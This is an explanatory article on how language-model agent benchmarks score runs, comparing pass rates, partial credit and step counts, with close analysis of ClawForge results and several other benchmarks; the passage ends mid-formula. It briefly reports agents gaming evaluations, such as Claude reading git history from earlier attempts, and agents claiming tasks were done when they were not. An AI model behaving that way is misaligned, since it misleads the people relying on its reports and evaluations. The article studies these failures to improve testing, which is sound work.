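# Pass Rates and Step Counts in Tests of Language-Model Agents

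## What an agent test records and what a pass rate keeps

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, operates other software. The model chooses an action, such as searching an inbox or editing a file. A surrounding program carries out the action and passes the result back, and the model chooses again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. They usually report the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that end with the task done.

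A pass rate scores every failure as zero, whether the agent did everything except the last action or looped until it ran out of steps. Other records from the same test can distinguish these cases, especially the number of steps, but also repeated look-ups and unnecessary changes. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this contrast for a benchmark of command-line office work.

### From instruction to final check

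A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It begins with an instruction in ordinary language and a starting state, meaning whatever files, bookings or calendar entries exist before the agent acts. The test software makes a fresh copy of that state for each run so that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from earlier attempts.

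The agent then works in a loop. It issues one action, the environment executes it, and the agent receives an observation, such as a command's output or an error message. Each turn of the loop is a step, although studies define its boundaries differently. The loop ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches the step limit, also called the interaction budget. ClawForge allows 25 steps. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, tested agents on replicas of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services, and ended a run after 40 turns or eight minutes. After the loop ends, a grading program compares what the agent left behind with the task's required checks.

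Testers look at the final state because an agent's own report can be wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation might pass that run.

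*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. A read fetches information, and only a write changes the environment.

Take a small office task, a shortened version of one in ClawForge. The instruction is to leave the Berlin release item on the task board alone and add the missing review meeting to the calendar. The task has three checks: the board item is still there, the board has no duplicate of it, and the meeting is on the calendar. The log of a good run might look like this:

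| Step | Action | Kind | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List pending tasks | Read | "Berlin release next step", pending |
| 2 | List calendar events | Read | No Berlin meeting |
| 3 | Add "Berlin release sync", 10 March, 09:00 | Write | Event created |
| 4 | List events for 10 March | Read | "Berlin release sync", 09:00 |

A full log also records error codes and side effects, in this case one new event and no new tasks. The pass mark keeps a single bit. Other runs at the same task could go quite differently:

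| Run | Steps | What the agent does | Checks met | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | Reads, adds the meeting, confirms it | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| Roundabout | 14 | Rereads the board, books the wrong day, deletes the event, books again | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| Early stop | 2 | Reads the board and calendar, reports success, stops | 2 of 3 | Fail |
| Endless reading | 25 | Alternates between the same two lists up to the limit | 2 of 3 | Fail |

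### Four measures

A run reaches task closure when its final state satisfies every required check. Write $p_i = 1$ if run $i$ reaches closure and $p_i = 0$ if it does not. Over $N$ runs,

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

Lai and colleagues call this strict accuracy. When testers repeat each task, the average pass rate also doesn't show how evenly the passes are spread across tasks. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly equal averages, 37.91% and 37.66%, but Opus passed all 20 attempts on 13.81% of the tasks and Kimi on only 3.16%. Kimi passed at least once on more tasks than Opus did.

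Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's checks that a run satisfies. If check $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the run earns $s_j$ on it, between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{partial credit} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j} .$$

Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial-credit scores can be much higher than pass rates. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks with map data, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved 12–33% of the tasks. (Those figures count operations rather than checks, but they show the same kind of gap.) Pysklo and colleagues add a penalty that sets a task's score to zero if the agent makes any change to the environment that the task did not call for. An agent that passes eight of ten checks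 but also deletes something unrelated therefore gets no credit.

Partial credit can give different failures the same score. In the Berlin task, with equal weights, the run that stopped early and the run that kept reading both earn two thirds. An agent that did nothing would earn the same, because two of the three checks already hold in the starting state. The step counts, 2 and 25, distinguish the two failures.

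To judge whether a step count is high, testers need to compare it with a reference length, which is the number of steps in a known solution written by a person or produced by a task generator. That solution need not be the shortest. One sample solution from Lai and colleagues, for a release task in Seattle, has eight commands, only two of them writes, and consults the calendar three times. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) state in *NFTBench*, a benchmark of transactions with blockchain tokens, that they have not verified that their reference solutions are the shortest. Pysklo and colleagues use the fewest calls to the service that an optimal agent would need, which is a different quantity and should not be confused with reference length.

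Steps per pass puts effort and success into one number. If run $i$ takes $k_i$ steps,

$$\text{steps per pass} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i} .$$

The top line includes the failures. It is therefore not the average length of a successful run, which can be much shorter. With $P$ passes and $F$ failures, the same figure is

$$\text{steps per pass} = \bar{k}_{\text{pass}} + \frac{F}{P}\,\bar{k}_{\text{fail}},$$

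the mean length of a passing run plus each pass's share of the steps lost on failures. If an agent could keep retrying one kind of task, with each attempt independent of the last, this is what a success would cost it on average. The figure has no value for an agent that never passes. Other formulas combine success and steps in other ways.

### Why testers grade the outcome

Testers could instead grade the route by comparing an agent's actions with a reference solution. Microsoft gives an example for the quiet-room request, in which the agent must fetch the booking, fetch the customer profile, modify the booking, and update the support ticket, in that order. An agent would fail if it looked at the ticket first, skipped the profile (which the task does not need), or repeated a read after a temporary error, even though it could still leave the right records behind.

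Anthropic likewise reports from practice that agents regularly find valid approaches the test designers did not anticipate, and that checks on the order of tool calls are brittle. *GISAgentBench* compares routes only as a diagnostic, because independent steps can come in any order, some operations can replace others, and a proper measure would first need a definition of which routes count as equivalent. Pysklo and colleagues raise the converse objection that an agent can make the expected calls without bringing about the intended change.

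I find no good reply to these points as an argument against prescribing one route.

Outcome checks can still be unreliable, because a check may implicitly require a particular route to the solution. SWE-bench is a family of coding benchmarks in which agents fix real issues from open-source projects and are graded by hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one version, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the instruction never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found tests that reject working solutions in at least 59.4% of the problems it examined. Those problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark and were ones that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is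 probably lower.

### What the pass mark discards

A pass rate leaves out how much effort a success took. Cao and colleagues point out that a success in 20 turns scores the same as a success in three, though the user may have had to sit through all 20. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried to measure how successes differ in quality. They scored 1,136 passing runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, comparing each run with a map of other passing solutions to the same task. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix through blind retries, without verification or through similarly weak work. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, and 18.7% of those passes were classed as lucky.

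These shares depend on where Sahoo and colleagues set the cutoff. Of the 122 lucky passes, 15 were valid but unusual solutions, so grading an agent's route can still misjudge valid work even when several solutions serve as the reference. Another 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps.

A pass mark also doesn't show whether the agent broke any rules. Cao and colleagues examined three models on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, and found that 27–78% of the reported successes included a violation, such as a misstatement of company policy. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so the exact range deserves some caution. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that, of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, 48 had at least one violation. Some violations are minor, such as writing to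 the user and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the customer's records.

Some harm does not show in the final state. Wang and colleagues graded 3,195 runs twice, once on the final state and once on the whole log. The final-state grader accepted 63 runs that the full grader rejected, and 43 of these contained a forbidden approval, which lets someone else move a token. Wang and colleagues then altered reference solutions to grant an approval and later revoke it. Comparing the starting and final states missed 239 of these 254 cases. The full grader caught all of them and accepted all 366 legal alternative routes the researchers had built. So a tester can search the log for forbidden events without requiring the agent to follow a particular route.

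For failed runs, the log is the main way to find out what went wrong. Microsoft inspected the log of each failed run and assigned the run to one category. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error or unsuccessful look-up that the agent did not recover from, and 12.1% involved a wrong change. In 2.5%, the agent looked things up but never attempted the required change. The endless reading in the Berlin example belongs in this last group, and the early stop arguably does too, so a category without a step count can fail to distinguish them.

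### Agents A and B

In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt ten tasks, and each task has a reference length of 5 steps and a limit of 25. Agent A takes few steps and stops on its own before the limit, even when it fails. Agent B takes more steps on every task and uses all 25 whenever it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passing runs | 5 runs of 5 steps | 7 runs of 15 steps |
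| Failed runs | 5 runs of 6 steps | 3 runs of 25 steps |
| All steps | 25 + 30 = 55 | 105 + 75 = 180 |
| Pass rate | 5/10 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Steps per pass | 55/5 = 11 | 180/7 ≈ 25.7 |

Agent B has the higher pass rate, but Agent A uses fewer steps per pass. Which one to prefer depends on how bad an extra step is compared with a failure, and neither figure measures that. Agent B's steps per pass also depends partly on the test's step limit. If the limit were 15 steps instead of 25, Agent B would still pass seven tasks, but each failure would use only 15 steps, and its steps per pass would fall to 150/7, or about 21.4.

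The step count alone doesn't explain Agent A's failures. Six steps is one more than the reference length, so the agent may have done nearly everything and left out one write. It could just as well have misread the instruction at the start and done six steps of the wrong work. A tester needs the partial credit or the log to tell which happened.

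## Two kinds of failure in the ClawForge tests

The ClawForge results include pairs of real models that differ in much the same way as Agents A and B. Lai and colleagues ran seven models on 362 command-line office tasks and recorded passes, partial credit and steps. They concluded that some models fail after short runs in which they leave out one operation, while others fail after long runs in which they keep exploring without finishing. Their figures support the claim about short runs better than the claim about long runs.

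### Tasks that start from half-finished work

A program generates each task and its checks from one of 17 scenario templates. It fills in details such as a city, a time zone and a recipient, sets up the starting state, writes the instruction, and does the intended work to produce a reference solution. According to Lai and colleagues, the public code contains 1,616 tasks, and the published results cover the 362 in its "hard" family.

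Most ClawForge tasks begin with existing work that is incomplete, wrong or out of date. The agent can use a task board, a calendar, email, chat, files, settings, weather forecasts and a scheduler for recurring jobs. Before it adds anything, it has to decide what to keep, repair and replace. It issues one command per step and has 25 steps. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and o3 from OpenAI, and Kimi-K2.5 from Moonshot AI.

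In one of the two tasks that Lai and colleagues describe at length, the agent is told that something in a Seattle release "was staged wrong" and that it should replace a stale next step. The board holds a low-priority item called "Existing Seattle release follow-up". The agent has to mark that item complete, add a corrected one, and put a matching meeting on the calendar. It fails if it adds the new item but leaves the old one in place, or if it clears the old item and stops there. Both mistakes were common. Lai's group calls them hallucinated completion, meaning that the agent acts as if it had finished after doing only part of the repair. In this scenario, Wrong-State Replacement, GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest pass rate, 17%, and three of the seven models never passed.

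The New York task requires the opposite judgement. The release already has its board item, calendar meeting and draft notes, and only a handoff file and a recap email are missing. Models that started creating things immediately tended to duplicate the board item and the meeting, and they failed even when the file and the email were right. Pass rates in this scenario, Interrupted Workflow Resume, ranged from 17% for Kimi-K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the spread to whether a model inspects the existing state before it acts. That is plausible, but they don't report in how many runs the model inspected first.

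The grading program checks the final state and a record of effects, such as files created and board items completed. An agent can therefore pass by different routes, although a few checks constrain the route. A replacement task requires at least one completed board item, so an agent that corrected the old item by editing it would presumably fail, if the software allows editing. In the two tasks whose checks Lai and colleagues list in detail, the last command of the run must also succeed. They included this check to catch a final write that went wrong, but read literally, it also fails an agent that completes the work and then makes one more look-up that returns an error.

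The Release Gate scenario, where no model's pass rate exceeded 17%, raises a more serious doubt. The sample instruction, for a release in Singapore, includes the request to "confirm the current model". To pass the checks, the agent must switch the software's settings to one particular Claude model, which isn't named in the instruction. Lai and colleagues call this a hidden constraint. Perhaps an agent can find the right model in the settings or in the command hints it receives at the start, but the example doesn't show where. If it can't, these failures resemble the ones OpenAI found in coding benchmarks, where passing hidden tests depended on details missing from the instructions.

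### Why the two rankings differ

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, 45.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest partial credit, 0.824. The pass counts in the table below follow from the pass rates. The last column also follows from the published figures, because a passing run earns full credit and the remaining credit must come from failed runs.

| Model | Pass rate | Passes out of 362 | Partial credit, all runs | Partial credit, failed runs |
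|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 164 | 0.787 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 153 | 0.747 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 148 | 0.808 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 147 | 0.824 | 0.70 |
| o3 | 39.5% | 143 | 0.807 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 140 | 0.788 | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 130 | 0.740 | 0.59 |

Opus finishes more tasks than Codex, but when it fails, it leaves more of the checks unmet. Nearly all of this difference comes from one category, state repair, which consists of the Wrong-State Replacement scenario and another scenario also named State Repair. Codex scored 0.676 there and Opus 0.498. Because the category has 92 tasks, it alone would put Codex 0.045 ahead in the overall average, more than its actual lead of 0.037.

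The clearest case of two models with equal partial credit but very different pass rates is also in state repair. Codex and o3 both earned 0.676, but o3 passed 33.7% of the tasks and Codex passed 13.0%. By the same calculation as in the table, Codex's failed runs in this category earned about 0.63 on average, and Opus's earned about 0.29.

Lai and colleagues infer from such scores that many failures are near misses and relatively few are early breakdowns. An average can't quite establish this, because a score of 0.63 could come from many runs that each missed one check or from a mix of nearly complete and hopeless runs. Agents also get partial credit for checks that hold before they act, as in the Berlin task. This is less of a problem for state repair. In the replacement task whose checks Lai and colleagues print, the agent must complete the old item, create a new one and create a meeting,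 and none of these is done at the start. Codex therefore seems to have done real work on many of the repairs it failed.

The paper sorts failures into five patterns:

- **Early breakdown:** the agent picks the wrong branch or the wrong object before it changes anything useful.
- **Incomplete closure:** the repair goes in the right direction, but one side effect is missing.
- **Stale-state mishandling:** the agent overwrites valid work, or adds new work beside the stale item.
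- **Hallucinated completion:** the agent stops after a partial repair as if it had finished.
- **Excess-step inefficiency:** the run uses many extra steps without getting proportionately closer to the goal.

Lai and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurs, and the patterns overlap. A Seattle run that completes the old item and then stops would fit both incomplete closure and hallucinated completion.

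### Steps by reference length

Lai's group also sorted the tasks by reference length and reported the average number of steps for each set. Each cell below gives the pass rate, the average steps and, in brackets, the steps per pass. The bracketed figures are calculated here from the other two and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | 5-step tasks (77) | 6-step tasks (115) | 7-step tasks (45) | 9-step tasks (72) |
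|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 48.1%, 6.2 (13) | 42.6%, 6.6 (15) | 28.9%, 8.2 (28) | 34.7%, 8.1 (23) |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.2%, 6.3 (14) | 39.1%, 8.1 (21) | 33.3%, 9.6 (29) | 37.5%, 8.5 (23) |
| o3 | 40.3%, 8.4 (21) | 49.6%, 10.3 (21) | 51.1%, 12.4 (24) | 15.3%, 9.4 (62) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.4%, 7.8 (21) | 41.7%, 10.3 (25) | 53.3%, 11.7 (22) | 25.0%, 10.3 (41) |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.7%, 7.3 (19) | 40.0%, 10.7 (27) | 53.3%, 13.7 (26) | 26.4%, 12.0 (45) |
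| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3%, 8.1 (20) | 38.3%, 14.5 (38) | 31.1%, 20.7 (67) | 37.5%, 14.8 (39) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.3%, 9.6 (24) | 46.1%, 16.6 (36) | 37.8%, 19.9 (53) | 37.5%, 14.9 (40) |

The other 53 tasks have 8-step reference solutions. Sonnet passed 69.8% of them and took an average of 17.7 steps per task, or 25 steps per pass. Subtracting each model's passes in the table from its total gives pass rates on these 53 tasks of about 68% for Opus, 51% for GPT-5.4, 43% for Codex and 23% for Kimi-K2.5.

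Lai and colleagues use these figures to distinguish two styles. Models that are "step-efficient but imperfect" use few steps compared with others on the same tasks and reach a short, mostly correct solution, but miss one final operation. "High-step low-conversion" models keep exploring without a proportionate gain in passes. Lai and colleagues give GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as examples of step-efficient models and Opus as the contrasting case.

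The 9-step tasks fit this description best. GPT-5.4 and Opus each passed 27 of the 72, but Opus took about 1,070 steps over the whole set, roughly 75% more than GPT-5.4, which took about 610. On the 6-step tasks, Opus gained a little from its longer runs. It passed four more tasks than Codex but took about 1,150 more steps, or nearly 290 for each additional pass.

Lai and colleagues say that extra steps are often redundant queries (reads whose answers the agent already had) or extra state mutations (writes the task did not need), but they count neither. A count should be possible, because the test software records every command and its inferred effects. Without one, we can't tell whether the extra steps in a long run were wasted or were careful verification, recovery from errors, or a slow but sensible search. Even the reference solution for New York lists all pending board items and then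 searches the board for the New York release, which the list had probably already shown.

### Where the styles don't fit

Codex is no longer a strong model when the reference solution has seven steps. It passed 13 of those 45 tasks, the fewest of any model. GPT-5.2 passed 24 and took 5.5 more steps per run on average, which adds up to about 250 more steps over the whole set, or 22 to 23 for each additional pass. GPT-5.2 also took slightly fewer steps per pass than Codex, 26 against 28, so Codex's shorter runs were not a good reason to choose it for these tasks.

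Short runs can also have very low pass rates. On the 9-step tasks, o3 averaged 9.4 steps, close to the two step-efficient models, but passed only 15.3%. Its 62 steps per pass are the second-highest figure in the table. By contrast, Sonnet took many steps on the 8-step tasks but passed more than two thirds. On the 7-step tasks it took even more steps, 20.7 on average, and passed 31.1%. A label such as "high-step low-conversion" therefore fits Sonnet on the 7-step tasks but not on the 8-step tasks.

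Pass rates don't rise or fall steadily with step counts across the models either. On 5-step tasks, the two models with the shortest runs pass most often. On 7-step tasks, the three models in the middle, at roughly 12 to 14 steps, pass far more often than the others. On 9-step tasks, those same three pass least often. Tasks with the same reference length evidently differ in more important ways, such as whether the agent must replace something or only add to it.

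Codex and GPT-5.4 both average fewer steps on the 9-step tasks than the reference solutions contain, possibly because they found shorter solutions. The Singapore solution has nine commands, but only four of them change anything, and it ends by rereading the calendar to confirm the new meeting. The New York task has an 8-step solution, but an agent could pass its stated checks with two commands, one to create the handoff file and one to send the email. Because the instruction is to leave the rest alone, the agent wouldn't need to inspect anything to pass.

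The other explanation is that the agents stopped early. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, because they combine passes and failures. Suppose Codex's 25 passes on the 9-step tasks took 12 steps each. Its 47 failures would then have averaged about 6 steps, which would suggest early stopping. If the passes took only 5 steps each, the failures would have averaged nearly 10, more than the reference. Both cases give the published average of 8.1. The test software may also have ended some runs. According to one description of the loop, a run can end when "a rollout stopping rule triggers", but Lai and colleagues do not say what that rule is.

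*CLASHarness* (2026), a later benchmark, gives the median number of steps separately for successful and failed rounds, which ClawForge does not. It tests agents that operate computers and come into conflict with one another. Its table covers 15 models, most of them newer than any in ClawForge. For every model, the median failed round was as long as the median successful one or up to five steps longer. For Claude Sonnet 5 both medians were 10, and for GPT-6 Astra they were 26 on success and 27 on failure. The models differed much more from each other, with medians on success ranging from 10 to 26 steps. In this test, at least, the length of a run depends mostly on the model, whether it succeeds or fails, so a long run is little evidence of how a model fails.

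*CLASHarness* also reports how many steps an agent took after the last action that the task required. Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 19.7 steps, 6.6 of them after that action. GPT-6 Astra had the longest runs, averaging 26.1 steps, but only 2.3 came after the last required action. Some of its earlier steps may also have been unnecessary, but this measure doesn't count those. A high step count therefore doesn't always mean that an agent continued after completing the work. ClawForge has no comparable figure, so the share of Opus's steps that came after the last required action is unknown.

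### Where Opus gained its lead

Opus passed 17 more tasks than Codex overall. Lai and colleagues don't give the number of tasks in each scenario, but converting their rounded percentages back into task counts can show where that lead comes from. The reconstructed counts fit together well. The percentages for Interrupted Workflow Resume all fit 30 tasks, the numbering of the published examples also suggests 30, and the category counts add up exactly to each model's total.

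| Tasks | Number | Opus passes | Codex passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted Workflow Resume | 30 | 27 | 10 | +17 |
| Other gap completion | 22 | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| State Repair scenario | 46 | 26 | 4 | +22 |
| Wrong-State Replacement | 46 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Multi-source reasoning | 86 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Workflow completion | 80 | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| Information transfer | 32 | 19 | 23 | −4 |
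| Duplicate avoidance | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| All | 362 | 164 | 147 | +17 |

The entire 17-task difference between the two models comes from Interrupted Workflow Resume. On the other 332 tasks, they tie at 137 passes each. If Opus leads because it inspects first, some of its extra reads were useful, and counting every step beyond the shortest run as waste would penalise them.

Opus's lead also depends on the State Repair scenario, where it gained even more tasks over Codex, though it lost about as many elsewhere. Without State Repair, Codex would lead by 143 to 138. The ranking depends on how many tasks each scenario contributes, and Lai and colleagues describe those numbers as settings that anyone can change when generating a new version. With ten resume tasks instead of 30, and the same pass rates, Opus's lead would shrink from 17 tasks to about six.

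In the printed examples, both repair scenarios start with a stale, low-priority board item and require the agent to complete it, add a corrected item and add a meeting. The State Repair example also requires a new handoff file, so if anything it involves more work. Yet Opus passed 26 of 46 State Repair tasks and one of 46 replacement tasks, while Codex did slightly better on the replacements. Opus's drop could be due to a real difference in difficulty or to one strict check that its runs kept failing, perhaps on the replacement item's name. The paper doesn't report which check each run failed, and that breakdown would be more informative here than the step counts.

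The State Repair scenario is the best evidence for Codex's step-efficient but imperfect style. Codex passed only four of the 46 tasks, although its partial credit across the category was close to the highest. Short runs that do much of a repair but omit one required change would produce this combination. It is unclear whether the omitted change usually came at the end, as "one final operation" implies, or earlier.

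### One run per task, and merged Claude logs

Each result comes from a single run per task. Lai and colleagues say they deliberately left out confidence intervals because they were building a benchmark, not trying to separate nearly tied models. They advise readers to give more weight to large gaps in particular scenarios than to small differences in rank. If the 362 tasks were independent, the margin of error on a pass rate near 45% would be about five points either way, which is too wide to establish the order of most of the seven models.

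The tasks aren't independent. Thirty versions of the resume task share a template and differ in details such as the city, so a model that misreads the template may fail nearly all of them for one reason. The difference between 27 and 10 passes is too large to explain by luck on individual tasks, but it is evidence about only one kind of task. The result on the 7-step tasks is weaker. With 45 tasks, the 24-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Codex has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, even assuming the tasks are independent.

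Faults at the model providers could also have shortened or disturbed some runs. The software records tasks that failed because of such a fault and tasks the agent finished after a disturbance, but the paper reports neither number. A run ended by a service error at step three would look like an early stop if it were kept in the average.

Anyone repeating the test also needs to set the step limit by hand. The published results used a limit of 25 steps, but Lai and colleagues warn that the software's default is 15, and the sample command on their code page uses 20. Opus averaged 19.9 steps on the 7-step tasks under the 25-step limit, so at least 49% of its runs on those tasks must have gone beyond 15 steps, and the default limit would have cut them off.

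The step averages for the Claude models also may not be comparable with those for the other models. Lai and colleagues warn in the main text that the Claude averages come from partly overlapping sets of logs, not from one uniform run. But one passage in the appendix lists Opus among the models whose averages come from the ordinary set of runs, and another names Sonnet as the exception. The paper does not resolve the disagreement. If only Sonnet is affected, the 9-step comparison between Opus and GPT-5.4 stands. If the main text is right, Opus's 14.9 steps and 37.5% pass rate may come from different sets of runs, and every steps-per-pass figure for Claude may have the same problem.

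## What counts as a step and what the count depends on

All seven models in ClawForge issued one command per step, so their counts share a unit. Other tests count differently, and some allow several actions in one step. The same work may therefore take three times as many steps in one study as in another. A count also depends on what the agent sees, which tools it has and how much it reasons before it acts. A large gap between two models' counts can therefore come partly from how the testers set them up.

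### One spreadsheet edit in several units

Suppose an agent has to put a bold total under column B of a spreadsheet and save the file. It writes a line of reasoning before each set of actions and ends with a message to the user.

| Turn | What the model sends | Tool calls | Screen actions | Thoughts, calls and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One call: take a screenshot | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | One call with five actions: click B12, type the formula, press Enter, click B12, press Ctrl+B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
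| 3 | Three calls: press Ctrl+S, take a screenshot, list the folder to check the file | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | A message that the total is in B12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 turns, 3 of them with actions | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The run has three, four, five, six or 14 steps, depending on the unit. The program that connects the model to its tools, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, also affects the count. If it accepts only one action per turn, the agent needs nine turns with actions instead of three. A limit of eight turns would stop that agent before its last check, while an agent that can send several actions in one turn would finish within the limit.

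*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on short web tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table, with a limit of 20 steps. In three of its four setups, a step was one action. In the fourth, which used a separate framework called Browser-Use, a step was a model turn with up to four actions, so an agent could take up to 80 actions within the same limit. Guan and colleagues call the Browser-Use step figures optimistic and don't treat them as a like-for-like comparison.

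Whether a step is a turn or a tool call matters less when agents rarely send several calls at once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents in three harnesses and counted each call to the model as a step. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, they also give the number of tool results, which works out at 1.05 to 1.11 per step. But a single tool call can run a shell command that chains several operations. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) split each shell command into segments before classifying what coding agents spent their time on.

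The largest counts come from studies that treat thoughts, actions and results as separate steps. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, chose this unit because grouping neighbouring log entries might link unrelated events. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs averaged 54 of these steps for the agent OpenHands and 152 for SWE-agent. If each turn has one thought, one action and one result, those averages equal about 18 and 51 turns. Percentages are safer to compare across studies. OpenHands' failed runs were 82% longer than its successful ones, and dividing both averages by three wouldn't change that.

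### Single and grouped actions on the desktop

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) provide the best measure of how much the choice of unit can affect a step count. They wrote a human solution for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, and counted its steps first with every action as a separate step, then with actions grouped into one step if a person could carry them all out correctly from the same screenshot. Clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling the column form one group, because everything needed is already on the screen. A click that opens a new window ends the group.

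| Application | Single actions | Groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (LibreOffice Calc) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Text documents (LibreOffice Writer) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Slides (LibreOffice Impress) | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Email (Thunderbird) | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Image editing (GIMP) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Web browser (Chrome) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

No fixed factor converts a count of single actions into a count of groups of actions, and the choice between them changes which tasks look long. Spreadsheet tasks need more than twice as many single actions as browser tasks, but almost the same number of groups. An agent that takes 13 steps on an average spreadsheet task matches the human solution if that solution is counted in single actions, but takes nearly three times as many steps if it is counted in groups.

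The input an agent receives also affects its step count. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 on one task per application with three kinds of input. The first was a screenshot. The second added the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen, and the third also added numbered marks on those elements. The image-editing task took 49, 17 and 12 steps respectively, and the spreadsheet task took 14, 50 and 10. Agent S2 had a limit of 50 steps, so the second spreadsheet run may have ended only because it reached that limit. One task per application is too few to establish which input is best, but the step count varied widely even though the agent stayed the same.

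Guan and colleagues have much more data on this point, from 2,910 tasks. GPT-5 mini solved 66.6% of them in no more steps than a person when it had the accessibility tree, but only 19.0% when it had just a screenshot and had to click by coordinates. Its overall pass rate also fell, from 83.1% to 48.9%. GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks with the screenshot alone (83.8%) than with the accessibility tree (81.5%), but it solved fewer within the human step count (48.1%, down from 56.5%). Changing an agent's input can therefore lengthen its runs without lowering its pass rate.

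### How testers make a reference length

Abhyankar and colleagues began with the sources that OSWorld lists for most of its tasks, such as answers in an online forum. They translated each answer into actions and checked that it worked. Two computer science students went through the data and then checked each other's solutions. They allowed keyboard shortcuts, but outside the operating-system tasks they avoided scripts unless the source used one, because a typical user wouldn't write a script to edit a spreadsheet. The human solutions are therefore short for someone using a mouse and keyboard, but an agent with a command line could sometimes finish in fewer steps by writing a script.

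For *ComponentBench*, one person did every task twice. Guan and colleagues merged consecutive keystrokes, removed accidental resets and kept the shorter attempt. They call the result "a practical reference, not a proof of near-optimality". Two more people repeated part of the work, and their step counts differed from the first person's by about 5% per task. Agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many steps as people, so the choice of person evidently isn't the main source of error. But all three people used the screen, and Guan and colleagues note that an agent that reads the page's structure may have a shorter route.

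A reference solution proves only that someone can do the task in that many steps. If the reference length is $r$, the unknown minimum is $m$ and the agent takes $k$ steps, then $m \le r$ and

$$\frac{k}{m} \ge \frac{k}{r}.$$

Because the shortest route may be shorter than the reference, dividing the agent's step count by the reference length gives a lower bound on its ratio to the shortest route, provided that both counts use the same unit. An agent that takes fewer steps than the reference may have found a better route or stopped early, as with Codex on the 9-step ClawForge tasks. When the reference is very short, small differences have a large effect on the ratio. Half of the human solutions in *ComponentBench* have at most two steps, so one extra look at the page can put an agent 50% or more above the reference.

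### Why later steps cost more

Steps also differ in how long they take and how much they cost. A language model doesn't remember previous turns on its own, so the harness resends the history at every step. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two desktop agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Clicks and keystrokes took less than 2% of the time. Planning took more than half, and most of the rest went to model calls that checked the work or chose between plans. These agents used older models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so the shares have probably changed.

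If the first call contains $p$ tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and each step adds $h$ more, then a run of $K$ steps makes the model read

$$Kp + h\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

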